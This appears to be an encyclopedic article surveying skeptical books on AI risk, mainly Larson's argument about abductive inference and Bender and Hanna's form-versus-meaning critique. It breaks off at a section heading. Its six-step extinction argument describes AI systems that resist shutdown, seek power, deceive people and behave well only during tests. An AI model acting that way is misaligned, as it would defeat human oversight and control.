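# Skeptical trade books on AI risk: AI Snake Oil, The AI Con, and the books of Gary Marcus and Erik Larson

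## The books, their authors and the argument they answer

Skeptical trade books on AI risk are written for general readers by authors who argue that technology companies, investors and the press overstate what artificial intelligence (AI) can do. Most of these authors also argue that warnings of human extinction distract from harm that AI products already cause. Five such books appeared between 2021 and 2026, after a forerunner in 2019. They answer popular books that treat advanced AI as a threat to human survival, including *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

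All the skeptical authors object to marketing that credits AI products with understanding or foresight they lack. They disagree about how well the technology works. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, call the progress of chatbots and image generators "genuine and remarkable" and reserve their harshest criticism for software that predicts people's behavior. Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con*, reject "AI" itself as a marketing term, though they grant that narrow, well-tested tools such as spell-checkers have a place. Marcus (2024), in *An Excerpt from Taming Silicon Valley*, calls today's systems "seductive but unreliable" and says he loves AI and wants a better kind of it.

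The authors differ at least as much on catastrophe. Before his book came out, Narayanan told TIME that AI "could pose an existential risk", but he disputed the probabilities people assign to it and the remedies they propose. Bender and Hanna consider such probabilities "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". According to *Who serves whom?*, a review from the Institute of Current World Affairs, Cory Doctorow regards hype and doom as two sides of one sales pitch. Erik Larson makes a narrower argument. In a passage reproduced in Conversational Leadership's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, he calls the future of AI "a scientific unknown" and denies only that human-level AI is inevitable and that researchers are already on the path to it.

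| Book | Author and field | Publisher and date | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | Erik J. Larson, computer scientist and entrepreneur | Harvard University Press, April 2021 | Human-level AI is not inevitable, and present methods do not lead to it. |
| *AI Snake Oil* | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists | Princeton University Press, September 2024 | Much AI, above all software that forecasts what people will do, does not and cannot work as advertised. |
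| *Taming Silicon Valley* | Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist and entrepreneur | MIT Press, September 2024 | Companies are pushing unreliable AI on the public, and governments must regulate them. |
| *The AI Con* | Emily M. Bender, linguist, and Alex Hanna, sociologist | Harper (US) and Bodley Head (UK), May 2025 | AI hype, rosy or apocalyptic, enriches a few firms and hides harm to everyone else. |
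| *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* | Cory Doctorow, novelist, journalist and activist | MCD/Farrar, Straus and Giroux (US) and Verso (UK), June 2026 | The boom is a financial bubble, and the question that matters is whether machines serve workers or workers serve machines. |

The forerunner is *Rebooting AI*, by Marcus and Ernest Davis, which Pantheon published in September 2019. According to Penguin Random House's summary, it argues that AI has succeeded in closed systems with fixed rules, such as games, but that an open-ended world calls for common sense, which statistics alone will not supply. The summary adds that, with wisdom, "we won't need to worry about a future of machine overlords". The tone had changed by 2024, and Leigh Bureau's description of Marcus's later book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, lists "even our extinction" among the possible outcomes. Both lines are publicity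 copy, so they are weak evidence of what Marcus himself believed, but the mention of extinction sets his later book apart from the others in the table.

### The authors

Larson works in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech. He founded two AI startups with funding from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, according to Penguin Random House's *Erik J. Larson*. In an interview, FARSIGHT's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, he traced his book to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast that computers would become as smart as people in 2029. By 2005 Larson had decided that this could not happen within twenty years without an unforeseeable scientific breakthrough. He argued against the hype in a 2015 essay for the *Atlantic*, which grew into the book, according to Broad (2021), *Ghosts in the machine*.

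Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton and directs the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Spike (2024) notes in *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI* that Kapoor, his doctoral student, had been a software engineer at Facebook. Their book began as Narayanan's 2019 talk "How to recognize AI snake oil", whose slides were downloaded tens of thousands of times. The other authors mostly blame sellers, but Narayanan looks first at buyers and argues that broken institutions create the demand for broken AI. He told TIME that personnel departments want software to pick good candidates because they receive hundreds or thousands of applications for each opening and cannot judge them properly.

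Marcus is a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, according to the Kirkus review of *Taming Silicon Valley*. He wrote his doctoral thesis on how children learn language, with an eye to neural networks, the kind of program that today's chatbots descend from. He later founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, and sold it to Uber. In May 2023 he testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Davis, his co-author in 2019, is a computer scientist at New York University who specializes in commonsense reasoning.

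Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington and a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, a much-cited critique of language models. Hanna directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute and was once a senior research scientist on Google's Ethical AI team. They met online in 2020. Two years later they livestreamed themselves mocking a Google researcher's long blog post line by line. They expected to finish in an hour, but it took several sessions, which became a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. Like the podcast, the book mixes scholarship with ridicule.

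Doctorow is the only one of the group without a background in research. Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026) introduce him in a podcast conversation, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, as a science fiction author, activist and journalist who advises the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization. He coined the word "enshittification" for the decay of online platforms. He considers the investment bubble, and the working arrangements that employers build on it, more important than what the technology can or cannot do.

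### What the terms mean

Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine a world whose only word for bicycles, cars and spacecraft is "vehicle". People there argue over whether vehicles harm the environment, and nobody notices that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the term "AI" causes the same confusion.

A large language model (LLM) is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer and to act. In the first stage, the program predicts the next fragment of a stretch of text. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next fragment, then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right fragment slightly more likely. It repeats this a vast number of times. The program has hundreds of billions of weights, sometimes trillions.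 No programmer chose them by hand, and nobody can read them like ordinary code.

Generative AI is the wider family of systems that produce text, images, code or sound, including ChatGPT and image generators. Predictive AI refers to systems that score people by forecasting what they will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or how long a patient will need care. The term doesn't cover LLMs, although they also work by prediction. Bender and Hanna prefer to speak of automation, which they sort into decision making, classification, recommendation, transcription or translation, and the generation of text and images. Their decision-making group, which includes software for setting bail and screening résumés, largely overlaps with what Narayanan and Kapoor call predictive AI.

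Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most tasks, or most economically relevant tasks, as well as a person. Authors define it differently, and some disputes about whether AGI is near depend on the definition. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, so a world in which people survive under the rule of machines would also count as a catastrophe. People who discuss such risks sometimes state a p(doom), their personal probability that AI will cause a human catastrophe. Bender and Hanna recount a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, asked those present for theirs. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent.

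### The six-step case

The usual argument for extinction risk from AI has six steps. Its defenders order and word them in different ways, but the core is this:

1. AI will pass human ability in most tasks. Brains are physical systems that achieve general intelligence, so no known law forbids machines from doing the same, and machines need not stop at the human level.
2. It may do so fast, because AI speeds AI research. Better systems help to build still better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement, and people might have little time to react.
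3. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its makers intend. Getting it to do so is the problem of alignment. Training selects for behavior, and a system can behave well in training for reasons that would lead it to behave badly elsewhere.
4. Capable systems need not have good goals, and almost any goal gives a reason to gain resources and resist shutdown. A system whose only aim is to solve a hard mathematical problem, for example, has a use for more computers, and it cannot finish if someone switches it off.
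5. Such a system could defeat human control, by outplanning people, deceiving them or acquiring the means to overpower them.
6. So safeguards must come first, before anyone builds such a system.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives an earlier and more cautious version of the argument. Its six premises differ from the six steps above. Carlsmith supposes that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful systems that pursue plans, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. He further supposes that some misaligned systems will seek power over people, that this will end in the disempowerment of all humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 he assigned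 a rough probability to each premise and arrived at about 5 percent for all six together. Because the probabilities are multiplied, each uncertain premise lowers the total. Six premises at 60 percent each, for example, would also give slightly under 5 percent.

Carlsmith's argument has no premise about speed. It still holds if progress is slow, provided that capable systems arrive by his date, so step 2 makes the danger more urgent but isn't essential to it. He adds a premise about incentives, which explains why people might deploy a system they have reason to distrust. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a claim about "situational awareness", that some systems will detect that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. If that is right, good behavior during a test is weaker evidence of good behavior afterwards, which strengthens step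 3.

A reader who rejects step 1, 3, 4 or 5 outright can reject the case without addressing the other steps. Finding the chain unlikely is not enough, because step 6 is a recommendation and even a small chance of extinction may justify precautions. A reader who only doubts the chain still has to show either that the probability is negligible or that the proposed safeguards would fail or do harm. Narayanan argues the latter when he tells TIME that slowing the technology, banning it or limiting it to a few companies are all "really problematic".

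Misuse by people is a separate route to catastrophe. A terrorist group might use a capable model to help design a pathogen, or a government might use one to make its rule permanent. These scenarios don't require anything to go wrong with the system's own goals, so steps 3 and 4 don't apply, and an obedient system makes matters worse. Narayanan gives misuse more weight than a machine revolt. He expects safety to come from studying how bad actors could use AI to harm others and defending each point of attack, and he doubts that a single technical breakthrough will provide it.

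### Kinds of evidence

The books use four kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions. Larson and Bender argue from principle, about the nature of inference and of meaning. If the premises hold, such an argument covers systems that nobody has yet built, but a single machine that does what the argument rules out would refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor, Bender and Hanna, and Doctorow rely heavily on reports of failures. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an 85-year-old patient whose insurance payments stopped after software predicted that she would be ready to leave care in seventeen days, although she was still in severe pain and could not push a walker without help. One such case proves that the harm happens, but it does not show how often, and it has little bearing on what a different system could do in ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with earlier stages in the history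 of computing. This comparison can show how progress has usually gone, but only if AI belongs in the same class as its predecessors, which their opponents dispute. Marcus tests models for mistakes. According to Publishers Weekly, he reports in *Taming Silicon Valley* that ChatGPT told him that one kilogram of bricks and two kilograms of feathers weigh the same. Anyone can repeat a test like that, but the result holds only for the version he tested.

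## Argument from principle: Erik Larson on abductive inference

Inference is the step from what someone knows or observes to a conclusion. Larson argues that people use three kinds, that AI researchers have built machines for only two, and that the missing kind, abduction, is central to intelligence. He took the idea from Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who died in 1914.

### Three kinds of inference

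*Common sense is a huge blind spot for AI developers* (The Next Web, 2021), a review of the book with an interview, first published on TechTalks, explains abduction with the example of a wet street. Someone steps outside on a sunny morning and sees that the street is wet. The sidewalk is dry, so it has not rained. A road-washing tanker is standing nearby, so the tanker probably washed the street.

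All three kinds of inference work with a rule, a case that falls under the rule, and a result. They differ in which two they start from, as the newsletter post *LLMs for theory-building* shows with Peirce's own example of beans in a bag. With the street, they look like this:

- Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result. Washing a street leaves it wet. A tanker washed this street. So this street is wet. If the first two statements are true, the third must be.
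- Induction goes from cases and results to the rule. On thirty mornings a tanker washed a street, and each time the street was wet afterwards. So washing a street leaves it wet. Each further morning adds support, though the next one could be an exception.
- Abduction goes from the rule and the result to the case. Washing a street leaves it wet. This street is wet. So perhaps a tanker washed it. A burst pipe would also explain the water.

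Peirce wrote abduction as a three-line schema. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be expected. So there is reason to suspect that A is true. Here C is a wet street beside a dry sidewalk, and A is the tanker. The conclusion is only a suspicion, and treating it as proof would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The schema also doesn't explain how anyone thinks of A, because A already appears in the second line.

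Larson's examples of abduction range from the extraordinary to the routine, according to *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, William Hasselberger's review of the book in The New Atlantis. Copernicus put the Sun at the center of the planets when most of the data could still be made to fit the older model. In Edgar Allan Poe's "The Murders in the Rue Morgue", the detective Dupin works out that an orangutan committed two killings that had baffled the police. Larson also follows Peirce in finding abduction in ordinary conversation and in seeing that a flower is an azalea.

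### The argument and its conclusion

Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. General intelligence requires abduction.
2. Abduction does not reduce to deduction, to induction or to a combination of them.
3. Machine learning is induction. (The older kind of AI, which follows rules that engineers write by hand, is deduction.)
4. Nobody knows how to program abduction.
5. So there is no known path to AGI.

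This conclusion is weaker than the claim that AGI is impossible, and Larson goes no further, in keeping with his denial that human-level AI is inevitable. Premise 4 describes what researchers knew when he wrote, and a single discovery could make it false. A reviewer for the Independent Institute points out that Larson never shows that abduction cannot be programmed, and suggests changing "Can't" to "Don't" in his subtitle, *Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do*. The reviewer also heard Larson speak at a conference and thought he was more pessimistic there than in the book.

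Some of Larson's admirers go further than he does. The information theorist William Dembski, quoted in Mind Matters' *No AI Overlords?* (2021), wrote that abduction "for now" lacks an adequate computational account. Another review on that site, *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences*, argues that machines "most likely will never" manage it, because any set of data fits many explanations. But people face the same problem and often guess well, so it does not by itself rule out a machine that can do the same.

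Larson does make one claim of impossibility, in premise 2, where he writes that in open-ended situations attempts to combine deduction and induction are "always doomed to fail". He also told TechTalks that the three kinds "can't be combined to get a third". If he is right and premise 3 is true, more data and faster computers will never produce AGI from present methods. The argument against today's AI companies therefore depends mostly on premises 2 and 3.

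Larson's argument, even if fully accepted, offers little comfort about extinction. It bears on the first step of the six-step case, that AI will surpass human ability in most tasks. It gives a reason to distrust anyone who names a date for that, but if we don't know how to build such AI, we also can't say how long it will take.

### Whether intelligence needs abduction

Few people doubt that humans reason abductively, and the Independent Institute's reviewer accepts that they do. But the reviewer suspects Larson of using "abduction" as a catch-all for human intelligence. The review cites the philosopher Igor Douven, who wrote in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* that the exact form of abduction is still controversial.

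The suspicion matters because premises 1 and 4 must use "abduction" in the same sense, and it is hard to find a sense that makes both true. If recognizing an azalea is abduction, intelligence certainly needs it, but software has been able to name flowers in photographs for years. Larson could reply that such software only detects regularities in pixels, but then recognizing a flower does not require abduction. If the word covers only leaps like Copernicus's, premise 4 is much more plausible, but premise 1 is hard to defend because most people are generally intelligent and never make such a leap. Larson needs a sense in between, such as the everyday ability to think of an explanation that nobody has suggested.

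Hasselberger objects from the opposite direction, arguing that computers lack far more than abduction. He can imagine engineers training a program to solve a mystery or interpret an ambiguous sentence, because those tasks have a definite goal. Friendship, conversation and reading a novel have no such goal, he argues, and understanding them depends on concepts such as guilt and betrayal that matter to people because of the lives they lead. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland: "The trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." This may be a good account of human understanding, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the extinction argument, which depends on what a machine can do, whether or not it cares about anything.

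In *In Erik Larson's New Book, a Cogent Case Against the Inevitability of True AI* (The Wire Science), Viraj Kulkarni makes the related complaint that Larson never defines intelligence and assumes the human kind is the only one. Larson can defend that assumption if AGI means thinking as people do, but most definitions require only that a system perform as well as people do.

### Formal accounts of abduction

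Computer scientists have written programs that do something like abduction, and Larson rejects two families of them. The first is abductive logic programming, which dates from the 1980s and 1990s. A programmer supplies a theory, a list of assumptions the program may make, and constraints it must not violate. The program then looks for assumptions that, together with the theory, entail the observation without violating a constraint. For the wet street, the theory might contain two rules: rain wets both the street and the sidewalk, and a tanker wets only the street. The constraint is that the sidewalk is dry. Rain would wet the sidewalk, so the program discards rain and returns the tanker.

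The search can take a lot of computation. Thirty possible assumptions give more than a billion sets to consider, and each additional assumption doubles the number. Well-designed programs skip most of them, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Ordinary deduction is also hard in the worst case, yet programs do it routinely, so this difficulty does not show that computers cannot do abduction.

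Larson told TechTalks that these systems reformulated logic programming, "which is a variant of deduction". That is true of the steps inside the program, but its answer, that a tanker washed the street, does not follow deductively from a wet street. A program that follows strict rules at every step can still output a guess, which counts against the idea that engineers can never get one form of inference by combining others. Galitsky returns to the approach in a preprint, *Tackling LLM Hallucination with Abductive Reasoning*, which treats the false statements that LLMs make as failed abductions and proposes using abductive logic programming to find their missing premises.

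The second family uses probability. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis A after someone observes C:

P(A | C) = P(A) × P(C | A) / P(C)

Here P(A) is the probability of A beforehand, P(C | A) is the probability of C if A were true, and P(C) is the overall probability of C. P(C | A) comes close to Peirce's second line, in which A makes C expected. Suppose that one morning the probability of rain is 20 percent, of a tanker 5 percent and of a burst pipe 1 percent. Rain would leave a wet street beside a dry sidewalk 1 percent of the time, a tanker 80 percent and a pipe 50 percent. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.002 for rain, 0.04 for the tanker and 0.005 for the pipe. If these are the only possibilities, the probability that it was the tanker is about 85 percent, although rain was four times as likely beforehand.

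Larson calls such models "abduction in name only" and counts them as induction. Larson (2025) adds in *The AI Enthusiast's Fantasy* that formal rationality of this type suits "small world" problems with known rules, like poker. His objection has some merit, because the calculation ranked three hypotheses that a person had already listed. The police in Poe's story could have applied Bayes' rule to every human suspect in Paris and still not identified the orangutan as the killer.

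A machine could write its own list of hypotheses, though. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out in full, since it requires infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever finish. Still, it is an exact account of a machine that forms hypotheses as well as ranking them. Researchers lacked a practical way to come up with a few good candidates quickly.

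### Whether training on prediction can produce hypotheses

Given the wet street and the dry sidewalk, an LLM will suggest explanations such as a tanker, a sprinkler or a leaking hydrant, without being given a list. Larson objects that machine learning can only draw on what the data contain. He told TechTalks that for such systems the inferences "have to be in the data, so to speak", whereas people do not just look to the past.

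The objection confuses how a model is trained with how the trained model answers a new question. Training is inductive because it adjusts the model's weights until they fit a great many examples, but the reasoning the trained model then carries out need not be inductive. For example, a program predicting the next word of a detective story, just as the detective is about to name the killer, will do better if it can work out from the clues who did it. Training therefore rewards whatever internal machinery helps with that. Such machinery may not develop, since a program might do nearly as well by learning that the killer is usually the least likely suspect, but the fact that training was inductive doesn't settle whether it does. Developers also train current models by rewarding correct solutions to problems, which is more like trial and error than finding patterns in a dataset.

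Larson also replies that engineers supply the abduction themselves. In a passage quoted in the blog post *yikes ive been peirced ive been abducted* (2021), he argues that a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built its own guesses about a game into the system that learned to play it, so that they came "from outside the inductive framework". This was a fair point about some systems, but by the time the book came out, DeepMind had already built MuZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go without a built-in model of the rules. People still designed the learning method, but that is a much smaller contribution than a theory of the game.

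Floridi and three co-authors (2025) side with Larson on LLMs, though on different grounds. They argue that a model's output can look abductive while the process behind it is statistical, without grounding in truth or meaning, and that the model cannot verify its explanations. The objection about verification has force if abduction means inference to the best explanation, in which the reasoner accepts the winning hypothesis. But Peirce's schema ends only with a reason to suspect that a hypothesis is true, and testing comes afterwards. On that reading, a model that offers a wrong explanation has made a bad guess, and its fault is stating the guess as if it were knowledge.

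Test scores are only weak evidence about Larson's claim. In 2023 Maksym Del and Mark Fishel gave language models 191 detective puzzles from a website where people solve them for fun. Each puzzle was about 1,200 words long and ended with a multiple-choice question. People who tried a puzzle solved it 47 percent of the time on average, and the best human solvers exceeded 80 percent. GPT-4 solved 38 percent, and the older GPT-3 models solved 28 percent, barely better than chance. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are evidence about the models of 2023, not those of 2026. The format also limits the test, because a solver who picks a culprit from four names doesn't have to invent a hypothesis, which is what Larson says machines cannot do.

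### Winograd schemas

Pronouns provide the clearest test of Larson's claims about language. Hasselberger borrows an example from Haugeland: "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammar allows "it" to mean the bathtub, but nobody reads it that way, because a wet bathtub would be no reason to leave a raincoat there. Larson sees resolving such a pronoun as a small act of abductive inference.

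The computer scientist Hector Levesque turned such sentences into a test in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, who had used an early example. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. With "small" instead of "big", "it" is the suitcase. Levesque wanted questions that people could answer easily but a program could not answer by looking up which words tend to occur together. Larson used schemas like these in the book as evidence that machines lack common sense.

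At a contest in 2016, the best program answered 58 percent correctly, not much better than guessing. By 2019, programs built on large language models and further trained on similar sentences answered more than 90 percent correctly. Larson's book came out two years later. Marcus and Davis, themselves skeptics, later co-wrote a history of the test whose title refers to its "defeat".

The programs may not have acquired common sense, because Levesque's collection was small and available online, and some of the sentences were easier than he had intended because word associations gave the answer away. Other researchers therefore built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 new problems from which they filtered out those with obvious statistical clues. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on it, against 94 percent for people. A program can still fail at common sense elsewhere, but there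 is no longer good reason to claim that machine learning cannot handle pronouns of this kind.

### What Larson has written since ChatGPT

Larson did not change his mind when ChatGPT appeared. In a newsletter post quoted in Mind Matters' *Mythic AI is Dangerous* (2023), he called it "an open question" whether AI could reach human-level intelligence and described LLMs as impressive but confined to text from the web and unable, for instance, to drive a car. His posts from the summer of 2025 include "There's No Escalator to AGI" and "Artificial Intelligence Is Still Just Automation".

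By 2026 his tone had changed. In *After AI*, Larson says that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, took in the text of his earlier book and then "impressively went about answering" the hard language questions he had posed there as notorious challenges for AI. (He is part of a class action against the company.) He concedes a "quantum jump" in AI's abilities, and in his own field, but is disappointed by how it came about. Earlier language models read a sentence one word after another. In 2017 Google researchers published a design that instead uses a technique called attention, which lets a model relate all the words to one another at once. Developers then added enormous quantities of text and computing power. Larson calls this "a tweak" that, in his view, has taught scientists nothing about where human intelligence comes from.

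This concession damages the 2021 argument more than he allows. He had offered those questions as cases that require abduction. If a model answers them, either the questions did not need abduction, which weakens premise 1, or the model does something that serves as abduction, which undermines premise 2 or 3. He could say that the model memorized the answers from his book, but that would not explain correct answers to new questions of the same kind, such as most of those in WinoGrande. The history also poses a problem for premise 4, because he had said that progress required a major scientific breakthrough, yet by his own later account a quantum jump came from relaxing a constraint.

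Larson still holds the underlying view. In *Augmented Human Intelligence*, which MIT Press first scheduled for October 2026 and Larson now expects in January, he and Ng maintain that most leading models rely on "statistical induction at scale". According to the publisher's description, they regard this as a conceptual limit as well as a technical one, and want AI that supports human judgment instead of imitating it. *Augmented Human Intelligence* restates premise 3 but shifts the emphasis from what machines cannot do to what people should build.

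### Discoveries and claims of AGI in 2026

AI companies credited their models with new mathematical proofs and scientific findings in 2026. The case for calling the mathematical work abduction is that checking a proof takes only deduction, while finding one also takes guesswork. A mathematician has to guess which intermediate statement would make the theorem follow, and logic alone does not determine which of the endless possible statements to try. That guess resembles Peirce's schema: if A were true, C would follow, so A is worth trying. A model also cannot have copied a proof from its training data if nobody had solved the problem before.

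The case against counting a machine's proof as abduction is that somebody has set the theorem as a target, and there is no surprising fact to explain. A system that tries many steps and keeps those that pass an automatic check is searching, and Larson said in 2021 that search "won't scale into commonsense or abductive inference" without a new understanding of inference. Whether a scientific finding counts is partly a question of fact. A model that proposes an unsuspected mechanism to explain puzzling data fits Peirce's description of abduction, but not if researchers had chosen the puzzle, gathered the data and already formed the hypothesis. Telling these cases apart requires a record of who proposed what and when, which press announcements seldom provide.

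*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a commentary in *Nature* arguing that LLMs are already AGI because they show enough breadth and depth when judged by the standard people apply to one another. Salvaggio rejects this claim and traces it to functionalism, the philosophical view that a mind is defined by what it does. If the commentary is right, Larson's conclusion is false, whether or not his argument about abduction holds. His defenders would have to say that general intelligence depends on how a system reaches its answers, which the usual tests do not measure.

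### Landgrebe and Smith's stronger claim

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible on computers, a claim Larson stops short of making. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), by an anonymous reader, condenses their reasoning to four steps: (1) building AGI requires emulating in software the kind of system that produces human-level intelligence; (2) such intelligence comes from a complex, dynamic system; (3) mathematics cannot model complex systems in a way that would let a computer emulate them; and (4) AGI is therefore impossible on computers, for what Landgrebe and Smith call "a priori reasons of mathematics".

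Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean roughly something like weather or turbulence. An engineer can treat a clock in isolation, because nothing outside it governs how it moves. A living brain is open to its surroundings, its behavior can depend on the distant past, and averages over its history are a poor guide to what it does next. Statistical learning needs examples drawn from a stable distribution, and Landgrebe and Smith say that a complex system keeps changing the distribution. The reviewer adds that biologists have mapped every connection among the 302 neurons of a tiny roundworm and still cannot model its behavior.

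The main objection is to the first step. Landgrebe and Smith define AGI partly as the ability to cope with problems about as adequately as people do, and that definition does not require a copy of the brain. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer notes that the brain manages much more than intelligence and that nobody knows how many of its processes a machine would have to reproduce. The third step is also doubtful if a rough model is enough. Weather is a standard example of a complex system, and computers forecast it usefully several days ahead without emulating it exactly. The reviewer considers it an open question whether computers can achieve general intelligence, and says the book's conclusions rest on "strong but leaky propositions".

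The reviewer also offers a less reassuring reading. People often build complex systems that they do not understand. If mathematics cannot capture such systems, engineers could still build an intelligent machine, but it may be impossible to formally guarantee that the machine is safe.

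## Argument from linguistics: Emily Bender and Alex Hanna on language without meaning

Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the same kind of pronoun puzzle as Larson. In one version, the police deny protesters a permit because "they" feared violence, and in the other, because "they" advocated it. Anyone translating this into French has to know who "they" are, because the French pronoun is gendered. Larson held that machine learning could not resolve such pronouns. Bender grants that a program can approximate the answer from patterns in text, but maintains that the general case requires understanding. High scores on these puzzles, known as Winograd schemas, therefore weaken Larson's argument more than hers.

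In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna claim that a language model learns the form of text but has no access to its meaning, and that readers supply the meaning themselves and credit the machine with it. In KQED's interview *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender explains that the word "word" covers both a spelling or sound and what people use it to talk about. Fluent speakers nearly always meet the two together, so they find it hard to imagine one without the other.

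### Form, meaning and intent

The argument comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a paper that Bender wrote with the computational linguist Alexander Koller in response to claims that language models "understand" language. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), in which *e* is an expression and *i* is the speaker's communicative intent. Intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants shut.

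The conventional meaning of an expression, *s*, stays the same in every context. "It's cold in here" always describes a temperature, but a speaker may say it to get someone to shut the window. The speaker starts with an intent *i* and picks an expression *e* whose conventional meaning *s* suits it. The listener hears *e*, recovers *s*, and then uses knowledge of the situation and the speaker to work out *i*. On this definition, understanding means getting from *e* to *i*.

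A model trained on text is given only the *e*'s. Bender and Koller conclude that such a system "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They support this with research on children. Dutch children who watch German television by themselves do not learn German from it, and infants learn to tell the sounds of Mandarin apart when a Mandarin speaker plays with them, but not when they are given recordings. This is good evidence about how children learn, but a program trained on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes may learn differently.

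### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

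O handles small talk well because it has seen plenty of it. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for an opinion. O doesn't know what a rope or a coconut is, but it has noticed that B tends to praise A's projects, so it sends praise. This satisfies A, who takes the message as the opinion of someone who has thought about catapults. Finally, a bear attacks. A grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon, and O has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller remark that A would now discover the deception, if A survived long enough.

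The catapult example illustrates their point about readers well, since A supplies all the sense in O's reply. The bear example is less convincing. O has read only the messages of two people, who may never have mentioned bears or weapons, so it could have failed because it had read too little. Chatbots that have read survival manuals now give sensible advice about bears. If O's failure was evidence that form is not enough to learn meaning, the chatbots' success is evidence against that claim. If Bender and Koller reply that good advice can come from form alone, then the bear example shows nothing about meaning.

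The paper won an award at the field's main conference but did not settle the dispute. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, traces it to a blog post, a reply and a long Twitter argument in 2018, and notes that the claim has also caused "outright confusion".

### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender and three colleagues, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, ask whether language models can be too big. They argue that training larger models uses more energy, while the people most exposed to climate change seldom benefit. The Maldives may go under water, for example, while developers build models for English and not for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. Developers also collect so much web text that nobody can check it, and the text overrepresents the views of people who write a lot online.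 They add that chasing high benchmark scores draws researchers away from studying how language understanding works.

After its points about energy and training data, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model stitches together sequences of linguistic forms according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot can repeat speech without understanding it. Readers make sense of the output anyway, or as Bender puts it in her lecture slides, "Coherence is in the eye of the beholder". This can cause harm if, for instance, extremists fill a message board with machine-written posts so that a newcomer believes many people share their views. The argument doesn't require the model to be useless, and the points about energy and training data would stand even if the model did understand language.

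Bender later explained why readers are so easy to fool. She says that listeners work out meaning by asking what this person, knowing what they know, must have wanted to convey by choosing these words, although people tend to think that the words themselves carry the meaning. This requires imagining a mind behind the text, which people do by reflex even when there isn't one. Joseph Weizenbaum saw this in the 1960s with his chatbot ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules, such as swapping "I" and "you" and turning a statement into a question. His secretary still asked him to leave the room while she used it.

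This is the best-supported part of the case. ELIZA showed that people will see a mind in a program that has none, so an impression of understanding is poor evidence of understanding. But it did not show that every program that gives this impression lacks understanding.

The word "haphazardly", which the 2021 paper uses to describe the stitching, is harder to defend, because a model computes its probabilities from everything in the preceding text. OpenAI's Altman replied to the paper in 2022 by tweeting that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Bender took this as an attempt to make his product look equal to people by belittling them. But the joke contains an argument, which *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile blog review, spells out. Neurons also learn by association, so a description of the low-level process cannot by itself rule out thought. The reviewer quotes Bender and Hanna's answer,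 that scholars from groups long denied full humanity have made the sharpest critiques of comparing people to machines. That may be a good reason to dislike the comparison, but it leaves open what brains do that a trained network cannot.

### Hype, and "AI" as a sales label

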